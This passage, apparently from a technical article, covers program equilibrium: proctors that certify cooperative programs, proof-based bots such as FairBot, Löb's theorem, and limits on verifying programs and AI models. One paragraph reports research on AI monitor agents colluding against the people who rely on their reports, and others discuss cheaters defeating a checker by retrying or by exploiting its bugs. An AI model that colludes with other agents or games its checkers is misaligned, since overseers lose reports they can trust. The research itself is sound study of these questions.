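The two remaining behaviours earn no more. Always cooperating earns 2 − 2δ, and cooperating only on 0 earns 1 + 2ε − δ if the proctor wrongly certifies that program at the same rate ε. So two conditional programs are in equilibrium whenever the condition holds.

If the proctor refuses one compliant program in ten and certifies one defector in twenty, compliance earns 1.9 and defection 1.1. If it refuses half of compliant programs, defection earns more only if it certifies more than a quarter of defectors. False certificates count twice as much as wrongful refusals because each one makes the other program cooperate instead of defect, which gains the defector 2. A wrongfully refused player also loses 2, but players recover half of that on average because they gain 1 when the proctor wrongly refuses the other player's program. If the proctor is sound, ε is 0 and the condition holds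 however many compliant programs it refuses.

An honest player who is wrongly refused a certificate can still get 0, though, by cooperating while the other player defects. The proctor can prevent this by also telling each program whether it has a certificate itself, with the rule changed to "cooperate when both bits are 1". Two programs that follow this rule both defect and get 1 if either lacks a certificate. Compliance then earns 1 + (1 − δ)² on average, or 1.81 instead of 1.9 when δ is 0.1. Defection earns 1 + 2ε(1 − δ). Compliance earns at least as much as defection under the same condition as before, δ + 2ε ≤ 1, so the new rule doesn't make cheating more attractive.

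These calculations treat ε as a fixed error rate, but a cheater can keep trying. If ε is 0.05 and each attempt is an independent draw, a player who always defects has a better than even chance of getting a certificate within 14 attempts. Defecting then yields more than cooperating, even with δ at 0. A cheater who knows of a bug in the checker needs only one attempt, so ε is effectively 1 for that player.

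### Programs that hand each other proofs

Programs could also exchange certificates directly, without a proctor. A commenter proposed this on *AI cooperation in practice*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. The programs in the post search through all proofs up to some enormous length for one about their opponent. The post's author guessed that the proof they needed would be about 10,000 symbols long, so a program would have to try about 2<sup>10,000</sup> candidates. Another commenter estimated, very roughly, that a home computer could search up to length 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to length 500.

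The proposal was that each program should give its proof to the other, which would only have to check it. Row's program receives Column's text and Column's proof, and cooperates if the proof passes the check. Column could not prepare a proof about both programs without having Row's text in advance, so the proposer suggested proving, about Column's program alone, that "this program cooperates whenever the proof it receives passes the check". This defines the check in terms of itself, which the proposer expected to fix with a form of self-reference, much as Howard's program refers to its own text.

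The objection was that programmers can write such a check in many ways. Proving that Column's program responds to one version of the check does not prove that it responds to another, so two honest programs with different versions would defect against each other. An extra space in the check would prevent cooperation, just as it does with MIRROR. The proposer agreed and added that the programs would also need compatible formal systems. The idea would save computation, but strangers would still need to coordinate beforehand to cooperate.

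With a proctor, the parties coordinate openly by agreeing beforehand on one rule, one formal system and one checker. The rest of their programs can differ in any way. The one-bit rule also avoids the self-reference, because it mentions only an input's value and not the procedure that produced it.

### Punishing moves instead of certifying programs

Other mechanisms act on agents' moves rather than their programs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, which compares four mechanisms for agents built on language models. One is repetition, which lets a partner respond later to what an agent does now. Another is reputation, which lets new partners see how an agent treated earlier ones. Neither helps when strangers with no track record meet only once. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better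 defected more readily in one-shot games.

Dolev, Schiller and colleagues (2011) designed a more elaborate alternative, a game authority for networks of self-interested computers, in *Robust and scalable middleware for selfish-computer systems*. Its legislative service lets the agents vote on the rules of the game, its judicial service audits their moves, and its executive service carries out the moves and punishes offenders. In each round, every agent first commits to a move through a cryptographic protocol that works like a sealed envelope, so no agent can see the others' moves before choosing its own. The agents then reveal their moves and agree on who has broken the rules.

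The authority never needs to see an agent's program, so it can handle agents that nobody can prove anything about. But like monitoring, it acts only after the offence, and Dolev and colleagues point out that an agent bent on causing damage will accept any penalty. To them, disconnecting such an agent from the network seems to be the only effective response.

The authority also works only if more than two-thirds of the agents are honest, or a majority if they can authenticate their messages, and if the executive service is trustworthy. In a dispute between two parties, a majority means both of them, so the authority is no use there. A proctor can serve two parties even if both would cheat given the chance.

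The two designs also differ in the conduct they enforce. Dolev and colleagues call a move foul if it is not the agent's best response to what the others did in the previous round. They want to stop malicious agents from accepting lower payoffs in order to harm the system, and they expect honest agents to be selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response is always to defect, so cooperating would be a foul. The agents would have to vote for different payoffs before such an authority could enforce cooperation.

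### Who chooses the rules, and who can refuse

A certificate shows that a program follows the rule, whether or not the rule is fair. For example, the parties could agree that Row's program always cooperates with a certified opponent and that Column's does so 60% of the time. A proctor could certify these programs as easily as two that cooperate equally, and Row would still gain a little, getting 1.2 instead of 1. The conflict of interest moves from the game to the negotiation over the rule, which a proctor can't help resolve.

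A party's bargaining position depends on what happens if it refuses certification. In the one-bit game, a party without a certificate can still play, and it gets a payoff of 1 against conditional programs, the same as it would without a proctor. It misses the gains from cooperation, but nobody can use the proctor to push it below its threat point. It may have good reasons to refuse, such as keeping its program secret or having a program too complicated to prove anything about. Its opponents still defect, because they receive the bit 0 for an honest refuser and for a cheat.

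A party loses more by refusing a rule if uncertified programs can't play at all. Suppose a marketplace admits only certified programs, and exclusion is worth 0 to Row. Row would then do better to accept a rule under which its program always cooperates and Column's cooperates one time in ten. That rule gives Row 0.2 and Column 2.9, although Row could secure 1 in the same game with no proctor. Whoever controls admission can therefore make a party accept a rule that leaves it worse off than having no agreement.

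The rule may also affect people outside the game. Two sellers who certify that their programs will never undercut each other are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma at their customers' expense. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents that are supposed to check on one another. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both gain when neither reports, then by cooperating they collude against the people who rely on the reports. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain, and the more cooperation emerged in simulations where higher-earning programs became more common. The designer of such a system would therefore want to limit what the agents can learn about each other, and would have the same reason to keep them from getting certificates.

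## What if each party's rule depends on a proof about the other?

In the one-bit game, a program cooperates because a proctor has certified its opponent. Without a proctor, the program could try to prove for itself that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperate if and only if it finds a proof. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Unlike a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, FairBot responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent is written.

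### Two programs that wait for each other

Suppose Row and Column both submit FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, provided they can search through long enough proofs. Most people expect them to defect, because a proof about Column's program seems to need a proof about Row's, which needs another proof about Column's, and so on without end. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

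In fact both programs cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can code program texts and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements such as "this program outputs C on that input" and "this statement has a proof in PA". The usual notation for "φ has a proof in PA" is □φ. Löb's theorem is:

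If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The premise is that PA proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". According to the theorem, PA can prove this only about statements that it can prove anyway, even though its proofs are supposed to establish truths. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

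The proof of the theorem uses a statement L that refers to itself, much as Howard's program refers to its own text. L is the statement "if L has a proof, then φ". Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then PA can also prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
2. L together with "L has a proof" gives φ. So if L has a proof, φ has one too.
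3. By assumption, φ is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, φ is true.
4. Step 3 is L itself, so PA has now proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and by step 3, φ is true.

Mutual cooperation takes five more lines. Let A be the statement "Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's" and B the statement "Column's FairBot cooperates with Row's". PA proves each of these:

1. □B → A, and □A → B. This is how the two programs work.
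2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This follows from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This combines lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves A and B, each program finds the proof it searches for and cooperates. The proof refers to itself, which avoids an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

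The argument needs only line 1, so the two FairBots may be written in different programming languages. They may even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that the systems share a common core in which this reasoning works. The same argument does not work for mutual defection, because a proof that the opponent cooperates makes FairBot cooperate, while a proof that the opponent defects has no effect on it.

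### FairBot and PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof in PA that the other program cooperates with it. So as long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. With Howard's payoffs, this means no program can get 3 against FairBot. Two FairBots get 2 each, so they are in program equilibrium.

FairBot also cooperates with a program whose entire text is "output C", since it is easy to prove what that program does. Barasz and colleagues, who call this program CooperateBot, consider this a fault because FairBot gets 2 when it could safely get 3 by defecting. Similarly, a person with a cold could say the virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but would hardly infect friends to repay it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) add in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that programs that exploit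 unconditional cooperators might drive them out of a population, making it harder for unconditional defectors to survive.

PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, makes two checks. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second check. The outcomes, with the row program's move first, are:

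| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

The second check needs a stronger system than PA because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires ruling out that PA proves this falsehood, which PA cannot do for itself. The stronger system, PA+1, adds the axiom that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot made both checks in PA, it would no longer cooperate with copies of itself.

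A program needs some check of this kind to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose a program's move depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with the program, and if the program cooperates with FairBot, PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it too. Since PA proves the same thing about both opponents, the program must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

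No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. They also stress that their setting is artificial, since it assumes perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require intractable computations. In games with several acceptable outcomes, such programs would still have to settle on one to aim for.

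### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined so far could not run on a computer, because it would search forever whenever no proof exists. A usable version checks only proofs of at most *k* symbols, and defects if none of them shows that the other agent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

Löb's theorem does not apply directly, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than *k* symbols. Critch proved a version for bounded proofs. Let φ(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two DupocBots with budget *k* cooperate". Suppose the formal system proves, for every *k*, that φ(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Then φ(*k*) has such a proof for every *k* above some threshold.

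There is a threshold because the required proof grows much more slowly than the budget, *k*. The proof has a fixed part and must also include the number *k*, which takes few symbols to write even when *k* is large. Suppose the proof needs 5,000 symbols plus 10 for each digit of *k*. With a budget of 1,000 symbols, the proof would take 5,040, so the programs don't find it and both defect. With a budget of 10,000, it takes 5,050, so both programs find it and cooperate.

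The theorem guarantees that some budget is enough for cooperation, but nobody knows the smallest one that works. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak formal system, then tabulating the smallest budget at which the programs cooperate.

Critch also proved that two differently written programs with different budgets cooperate if both budgets are large enough and both programs are fair. A fair program always cooperates if there is a sufficiently short proof that its opponent cooperates. The proof length it must allow grows with the length of the opponent's code, because reasoning about a longer program takes more symbols.

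Finding the proof is a separate difficulty, because a program that tries all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length. The LessWrong commenters therefore wanted programs to hand each other proofs. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the right proof first, they cooperate within a fraction of a second. However, the right proof depends on how their owners wrote the two programs, so faster searches require tighter common standards. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer, but leave open how much the two programs could then differ.

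### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof, of at most *k* symbols, that its opponent defects against it. It therefore never defects against a program that cooperates with it. When *k* is large, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. A proof that they both defect would make them both defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

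DupocBot is never exploited, whatever its budget, but CupodBot can be. With a budget of 10 symbols, CupodBot can't prove even that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion symbols would be plenty for this proof.

They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but could not prove it. They saw that symmetry might provide a proof, because if exchanging C and D turns one program into the other, the two should make opposite moves. But the programs' formal system might treat the letters C and D differently, in which case one of two mirror-image statements could have a short proof while the other had none.

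Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by specifying a formal system with no such difference. It consists of PA plus two symbols, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Swapping the symbols for C and D throughout a valid proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length.

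DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot plays C against DupocBot". Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, and it turns this statement into "DupocBot plays D against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. With equal budgets, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, so DupocBot would have proved a false statement, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0.

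This holds for every budget, unlike the results that rely on Löb's theorem. But it depends on the formal system, so it might not hold in one that handles the two symbols differently.

### Checking the theory by machine

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In what they presented as an easy exercise, their answer was that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also yields a proof of the statement it searches for. Because a proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that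 such a proof exists.

To guard against such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean 4, a proof assistant. The code is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, and Lean's checker verified every proof. A reader still has to check that ten definitions, such as those of a program and of a proof's length, mean what they should.

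About 96,000 of the lines support a single step of the bounded theorem. This step corresponds to the first step in the proof of Löb's theorem, where PA confirms that L has a proof. In the bounded version, the confirmation must fit a limited budget. Critch and colleagues had assumed that its length grows in proportion to the length of the proof being confirmed. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in that length. This bound is enough because the proofs being confirmed are so short compared with *k* that their confirmations still fit the budget when *k* is large.

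They compared twelve programs, which form 78 pairs when each program is also paired with itself. They determined the outcome for 69 pairs. For the other nine, they proved what would happen under each possible answer to an open question about proof length.

Sometimes one program has to prove that another program's search fails. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with DupocBot, because the statement it tries to prove is false. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove within its own budget that CupodTrollBot cooperates. It's easy to prove that DupocBot is not CupodBot, but DupocBot also needs to prove that CupodTrollBot finds no proof that it is, which means ruling out short proofs of false statements.

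The formal system can prove, for any particular number *n*, that no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. One way is to check every such proof, but writing out that check would take an enormous number of symbols. Logicians know that the shortest proof of this fact has a length in symbols of at least *n* raised to some positive power, but not whether about *n* symbols are enough. DupocBot cooperates if it can find the proof it needs and defects otherwise, while CupodTrollBot cooperates in both cases. Showing that DupocBot can find its proof would also settle whether about *n* symbols are enough.

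When a program's search for a proof fails, there may be no proof of that failure within the same length limit. For example, a program might search for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that it will defect against a copy of itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false, which can't happen in a sound system. The program therefore defects, but no proof that it does so fits within *k* symbols.

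The same difficulty affects PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues could use a stronger formal system for its second check, but a program with a limited budget also has to fit the proof within that budget. Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot with a limited budget. It cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot if the proofs it needs fit. Otherwise it defects against both, losing the cooperation that PrudentBot was meant to keep while improving on FairBot.

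### Simulating the other program

A program can also run its opponent's code and copy the result, instead of proving anything about it. Two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) belongs to a line of work that avoids this with a random stopping rule. With a small probability *s*, the program cooperates at once. Otherwise it gives the opponent's program its own code as input and copies the move that program makes.

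When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance *s* of being the last. If *s* is 0.01, the chain averages about 100 programs. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the next, so both players' programs always cooperate.

Suppose Column submits such a program, and Row submits one that cooperates against it with probability *p*. Column's program then cooperates with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. Row gets 1, plus 2 times the probability that Column's program cooperates, minus *p*, which comes to

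1 + 2*s* + (1 − 2*s*)*p*.

If *s* is less than one half, this is highest when *p* is 1, and Row gets 2. Always defecting gives Row 1 + 2*s*, or 1.02 when *s* is 0.01. Two simulating programs are therefore in equilibrium. Unlike FairBot, though, they are slightly exploitable, because against a defector they cooperate one time in a hundred and so average 0.99 instead of 1.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since characterised the equilibria that simulating programs can reach. Levine notes that proponents consider simulation more robust and less mind-bending than proof search. Simulation has no unknown threshold and doesn't require anyone to find a proof. But it does require running the opponent's program, whereas a proof can cover a long computation without carrying it out. Critch and colleagues respond to the charge that proof search is inefficient by arguing that it can be faster than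 simulation if it first tries statements that break the loop between the two programs.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that searches for proofs can cooperate with one that simulates, so their owners need not agree on a method beforehand. Löb's theorem again explains why. If FairBot cooperates with the simulating program, that program cooperates too, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. A proof that FairBot cooperates therefore yields a proof that the simulating program does, and FairBot responds to that proof by cooperating. So if the statement "FairBot cooperates" has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it does have one.

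### What a proctor saves and what it costs

With a proctor, neither program has to reason about the other. A certificate in the one-bit game concerns one program's response to one input, so its proof doesn't need Löb's theorem or a budget above an unknown threshold.

A proctor saves more work as the number of programs grows. If 100 programs play each other, a proctor needs 100 certificates, while DupocBots would have to search for proofs about 4,950 pairs. Each program already there would also have to run a new search whenever another is added.

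In exchange, the parties need a shared authority, and their programs have to rely on the bits it sends. Two FairBots only have to read each other's text and use formal systems with enough in common, so they are better suited to parties who can't agree on a proctor or haven't arranged one before they meet.

The parties also need a shared rule. One market might require programs to cooperate whenever the opponent has a certificate, while another might require this only when both programs have one. A program from the second market may defect when only its opponent has a certificate, so the first market's proctor would refuse it. Both owners are willing to cooperate, but their programs defect and get 1 each.

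## Which rules can no proctor certify for every program?

Even if the parties share a proctor, a rule and a formal system, some programs that follow the rule will not get certificates. A better prover or a faster computer would not change this, because anyone who has the text of a sound proctor can write a compliant program that the proctor cannot certify.

### A program that defies the verdict

Suppose the rule is "never output D", and the proctor always certifies or refuses a program within a finite time. The following program contains a copy of the proctor and refers to its own text in the same way as Howard's program:

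```
verdict = proctor(this program's text, "never output D")
if verdict = certified:
    output D
otherwise:
    output C
```

If the proctor certifies this program, the program outputs D and breaks the rule, so the proctor is not sound. A sound proctor must therefore refuse it. But then the program outputs C and follows the rule, so the proctor has refused a compliant program. No proctor that always answers can be both sound and complete for this rule.

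Letting the proctor search forever instead of refusing doesn't help. If the proctor never finds a certificate, the program waits forever for a verdict and never outputs D, so it follows the rule but still has no certificate.

The proctor can't use this argument to certify that the program complies, because the argument assumes that the proctor is sound, and by Löb's theorem the proctor's own formal system can't prove that. A second proctor, whose formal system includes the first one's soundness as an extra axiom, can certify the program. But somebody can then write another program that does the opposite of the second proctor's verdict.

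### Halting, Rice and Gödel

No proctor can correctly judge, for every program, whether it follows the rule "never output D". In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A program that runs some computation and then outputs D follows the rule exactly when the computation never stops, so a proctor that judged every program correctly would solve the halting problem. Even a single short program can be very hard to judge. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians took over 350 years to prove the theorem, which showed that the program never stops.

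Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to other rules. If a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the text contains the instruction "output D".

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, has some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. The halting problem shows why, at least for systems that prove only true statements. If such a system could prove or disprove every statement of the form "this computation never stops", a machine could list proofs until it found the answer and so solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. When the proctor searches forever,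 "this program never outputs D" is true but has no proof.

### What finite evidence can confirm

These theorems rule out a proctor that is right about every program, but a proctor might still be able to confirm every violation, or every case of compliance. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a single-author preprint, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out which of these is possible for three rules. Pérez-Acle describes the paper's ingredients as classical and its contribution as organising them around one question. The paper's setting is a gatekeeper that reads programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on how long they run. A rulebook is a finite text, and each of its verdicts comes with a certificate that a machine can check. One rulebook lists programs that comply, as a proctor does, and another lists programs that don't.

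The rules are:

- **Safety:** the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- **Confidentiality:** the program publishes the same values in the same order whichever of two secrets it receives. Differences in timing don't count.
- **Response:** the program eventually answers every input.

| Rule | Can finite evidence confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
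|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

A "no" means that every sound rulebook leaves out some of the programs in question, although it may certify many others.

A safety violation can be proved by giving the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden operation. Anyone can confirm this by running the program that far. To show that compliance can't always be certified, Pérez-Acle takes an arbitrary search, which may or may not end, and builds a program that runs it and then performs the forbidden operation. The program is safe exactly when the search never ends. If every safe program had a certificate, one could run the search while looking for a certificate. One of the two would eventually succeed, which would solve the halting problem.

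The same method works for both following and breaking the other rules. A program that publishes its secret once a search ends keeps the secret exactly when the search never ends. To hide a leak, a program can publish 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but only after the search ends if the secret is 1. It leaks exactly when the search never ends, but an observer who has seen nothing so far can't tell whether the 0 is still coming.

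A program that answers only after the search ends breaks the response rule exactly when the search never ends. Another program runs the search for *n* steps on input *n*, and answers only if the search has not ended by then. It answers every input, and so follows the rule, exactly when the search never ends.

Pérez-Acle also proves which rules about visible behaviour can be fully confirmed by finite evidence. For such a rule, every compliant program must produce a finite record of events that proves compliance whatever the program does later, and a machine must be able to list the records that count. "Calls the audit procedure on input 0" meets these conditions, but rules with "never" or "on every input" do not. He therefore advises rule writers to require something that a program visibly does.

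The one-bit rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition. A program follows "cooperate when the bit is 1" if it outputs C on input 1, so the proctor can run it on that input and use the number of steps as the certificate. Every compliant program therefore has a certificate. A version of the self-defeating program doesn't comply, because it waits for the proctor's result while the proctor is running it, and so never outputs C. The proctor may run such a program forever, so the parties still need a time limit. By contrast, a program that reads its opponent's full text has infinitely many possible inputs, and no finite record can cover a rule about all of them.

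### Programs that a rulebook leaves out

For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a compliant program that the rulebook doesn't certify and that is only a constant number of bits longer than the rulebook's checker. The program contains the checker and tries one possible certificate after another. If it finds one that certifies the program itself as safe, it performs the forbidden operation. Because the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation.

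He built these programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. None got a certificate, and none performed the forbidden operation within 100,000 steps. Adding an omitted program to the rulebook as a special case would not make the rulebook complete, because it would still omit infinitely many others.

A program that doesn't refer to the proctor can be just as hard to certify. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a certificate would prove the conjecture. Testing helps little because there is no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The program passed all his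 tests, which ran for up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

### What a time limit costs

If the rule covers only the first *T* steps, a proctor can decide whether a program follows it by running the program for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is right about every program can be much faster in the worst case.

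If *T* is 1,000 and a checker always answers within 500 steps, a program can run the checker on its own text and do the opposite of the verdict before the limit. If the checker instead runs the program for all 1,000 steps, time runs out before the program gets a verdict. The program has not performed the forbidden operation, so the checker correctly passes it. The program's text grows only with the number of digits in *T*. Raising the limit from a thousand steps to a trillion adds nine digits to the text but multiplies the checker's work by about a billion.

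Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran programs for the full limit was always right about the program written against it. The other seven were always wrong about theirs, including one that ran programs for half the limit, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

The same reasoning answers the objection that real computers have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle. A computer with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> states, and a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps for some programs. Even with 64 bits of memory, such a check would be as impractical as testing a program on every 64-bit number.

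These bounds apply to checkers that work from the program alone and never abstain. Checking a certificate from the supplier can be much quicker than deciding from the program alone. Complexity theorists don't know whether every program has a short, quickly checkable certificate showing that it does or doesn't follow a rule with a time limit.

### How random programs behave

To find out how often ordinary programs cause these problems, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule almost immediately. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe program of any length.

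Longer tests did not remove every error for confidentiality. With limits from 64 to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. At the limits examined in detail, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one record was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

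Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from programs designed to cause it rather than from typical programs. The figures come from instructions chosen uniformly at random, so they do not show how often programs written by people would cause it. They also leave out programs whose true status he could not determine.

A cheater gains by submitting a program that delays its violation until after a test has ended, so tests can't replace proofs, even if random programs that break the rules rarely pass. A sound proctor must also refuse some compliant programs, but nobody gains by submitting one.

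### Leaving the proof to the supplier

The main reply to these impossibility results is that a proctor does not have to judge arbitrary programs. It can refuse any program that comes without a valid proof, as the host does in proof-carrying code. Honest parties know this in advance, so they can write programs that are easy to prove compliant. For example, the owner of the self-defeating program can instead submit "output C", which behaves the same way and gets a certificate immediately.

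Pérez-Acle's final theorem states when a gatekeeper can admit every program it is required to admit, never admit one that breaks the rule, and always answer. This is possible exactly when some set contains all the required programs and no forbidden ones, and an algorithm can decide which programs belong to it. If the gatekeeper may keep programs waiting instead of refusing them, the algorithm only has to confirm members. For example, the parties might agree to admit every program that consists of two instructions, one to load a number and one to return it. A machine can recognise these programs by their form, and they all follow all three rules. The parties can't require the gatekeeper to admit every compliant program, but they may not need to.

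How much honest parties lose depends on whether they can rewrite their programs without changing their behaviour. They can always do this for the safety rule, provided a machine can recognise the forbidden operation. The owner replaces each instance of that operation with "stop". A compliant program never reached those instructions, so it behaves as before. The Goldbach program becomes one that stops if it finds a counterexample, so it can be certified without anyone settling the conjecture.

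Confidentiality takes more computation. The owner can have the program run twice, once with the real secret and once with a fixed value in its place. The first run supplies any private results, and only the second may publish anything, so the published values can't depend on the secret. If the original program was compliant, they are the same values it would have published.

For the response rule, the owner can add a countdown that gives a default answer when time runs out, which changes nothing if the program always finished in time. Some programs that follow the rule still could not be certified, however they were rewritten. One such program lists all the programs certified to answer every input with a number. On input *n*, it runs the *n*th program on the list on that input and adds 1 to the answer. It always answers, but it differs from every certified program on some input, so no program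 with the same behaviour has a certificate. This matters little in practice, because if a program always finishes within some limit that the formal system can prove to be finite, a countdown set to that limit produces a certifiable equivalent.

The main drawbacks are therefore extra computation and the work of rewriting, but rewriting doesn't help with every rule. One example is the rule that an auction must make it in each participant's interest to bid honestly. Checking this rule requires comparing a participant's payoffs in different runs. No single operation breaks it, so there is no operation to block, and the designer has to prove a theorem about the whole mechanism.

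### What restricted forms cost

If owners don't rewrite their programs, a simple list of acceptable forms can exclude many compliant ones. Pérez-Acle measured this on small machines with three to five states, where he could determine exactly which ones complied. A list that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list that admitted only machines that publish nothing accepted 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Both lists are very crude. In a separate experiment on all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions, more careful methods correctly classified 98.2% as safe or unsafe and left the rest undecided.

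A restricted programming language can make programs easier to check. If it fixes the number of passes through each loop before the loop starts, for instance, every program stops, but some rules remain undecidable. On input *n*, a program can run a search for *n* steps, then output D if the search has ended and C if it has not. This program follows the rule "never output D" exactly when the search never ends. Restricting the inputs to a small, fixed set removes this difficulty, since the proctor can then run the program on each one.

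Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make a similar reply for AI. They use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether its outputs always meet a given standard. They therefore propose building models from parts with proven properties instead of verifying arbitrary models afterwards. One design adds a filter that tests each output and replaces any that fails with a default that passes. As long as the model inside stops, the filtered output always meets the standard.

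The program that shares out 100 units could use such a filter. Any other program could propose the grants, as long as a final step limited each one to between 0 and the amount left. The proof would only have to cover that final step. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that filtering takes extra computation and may make the outputs less accurate. They consider writing the test the main practical difficulty.

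The filter's guarantee also covers only one output at a time. An AI agent may call a model repeatedly in a loop, and the loop may never end even if each call does. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This limits how long the agent can work on a task. It makes the agent's properties decidable, but it doesn't guarantee that they are the desired ones, and checking them might still take too long.

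### Decision rules that observe each other

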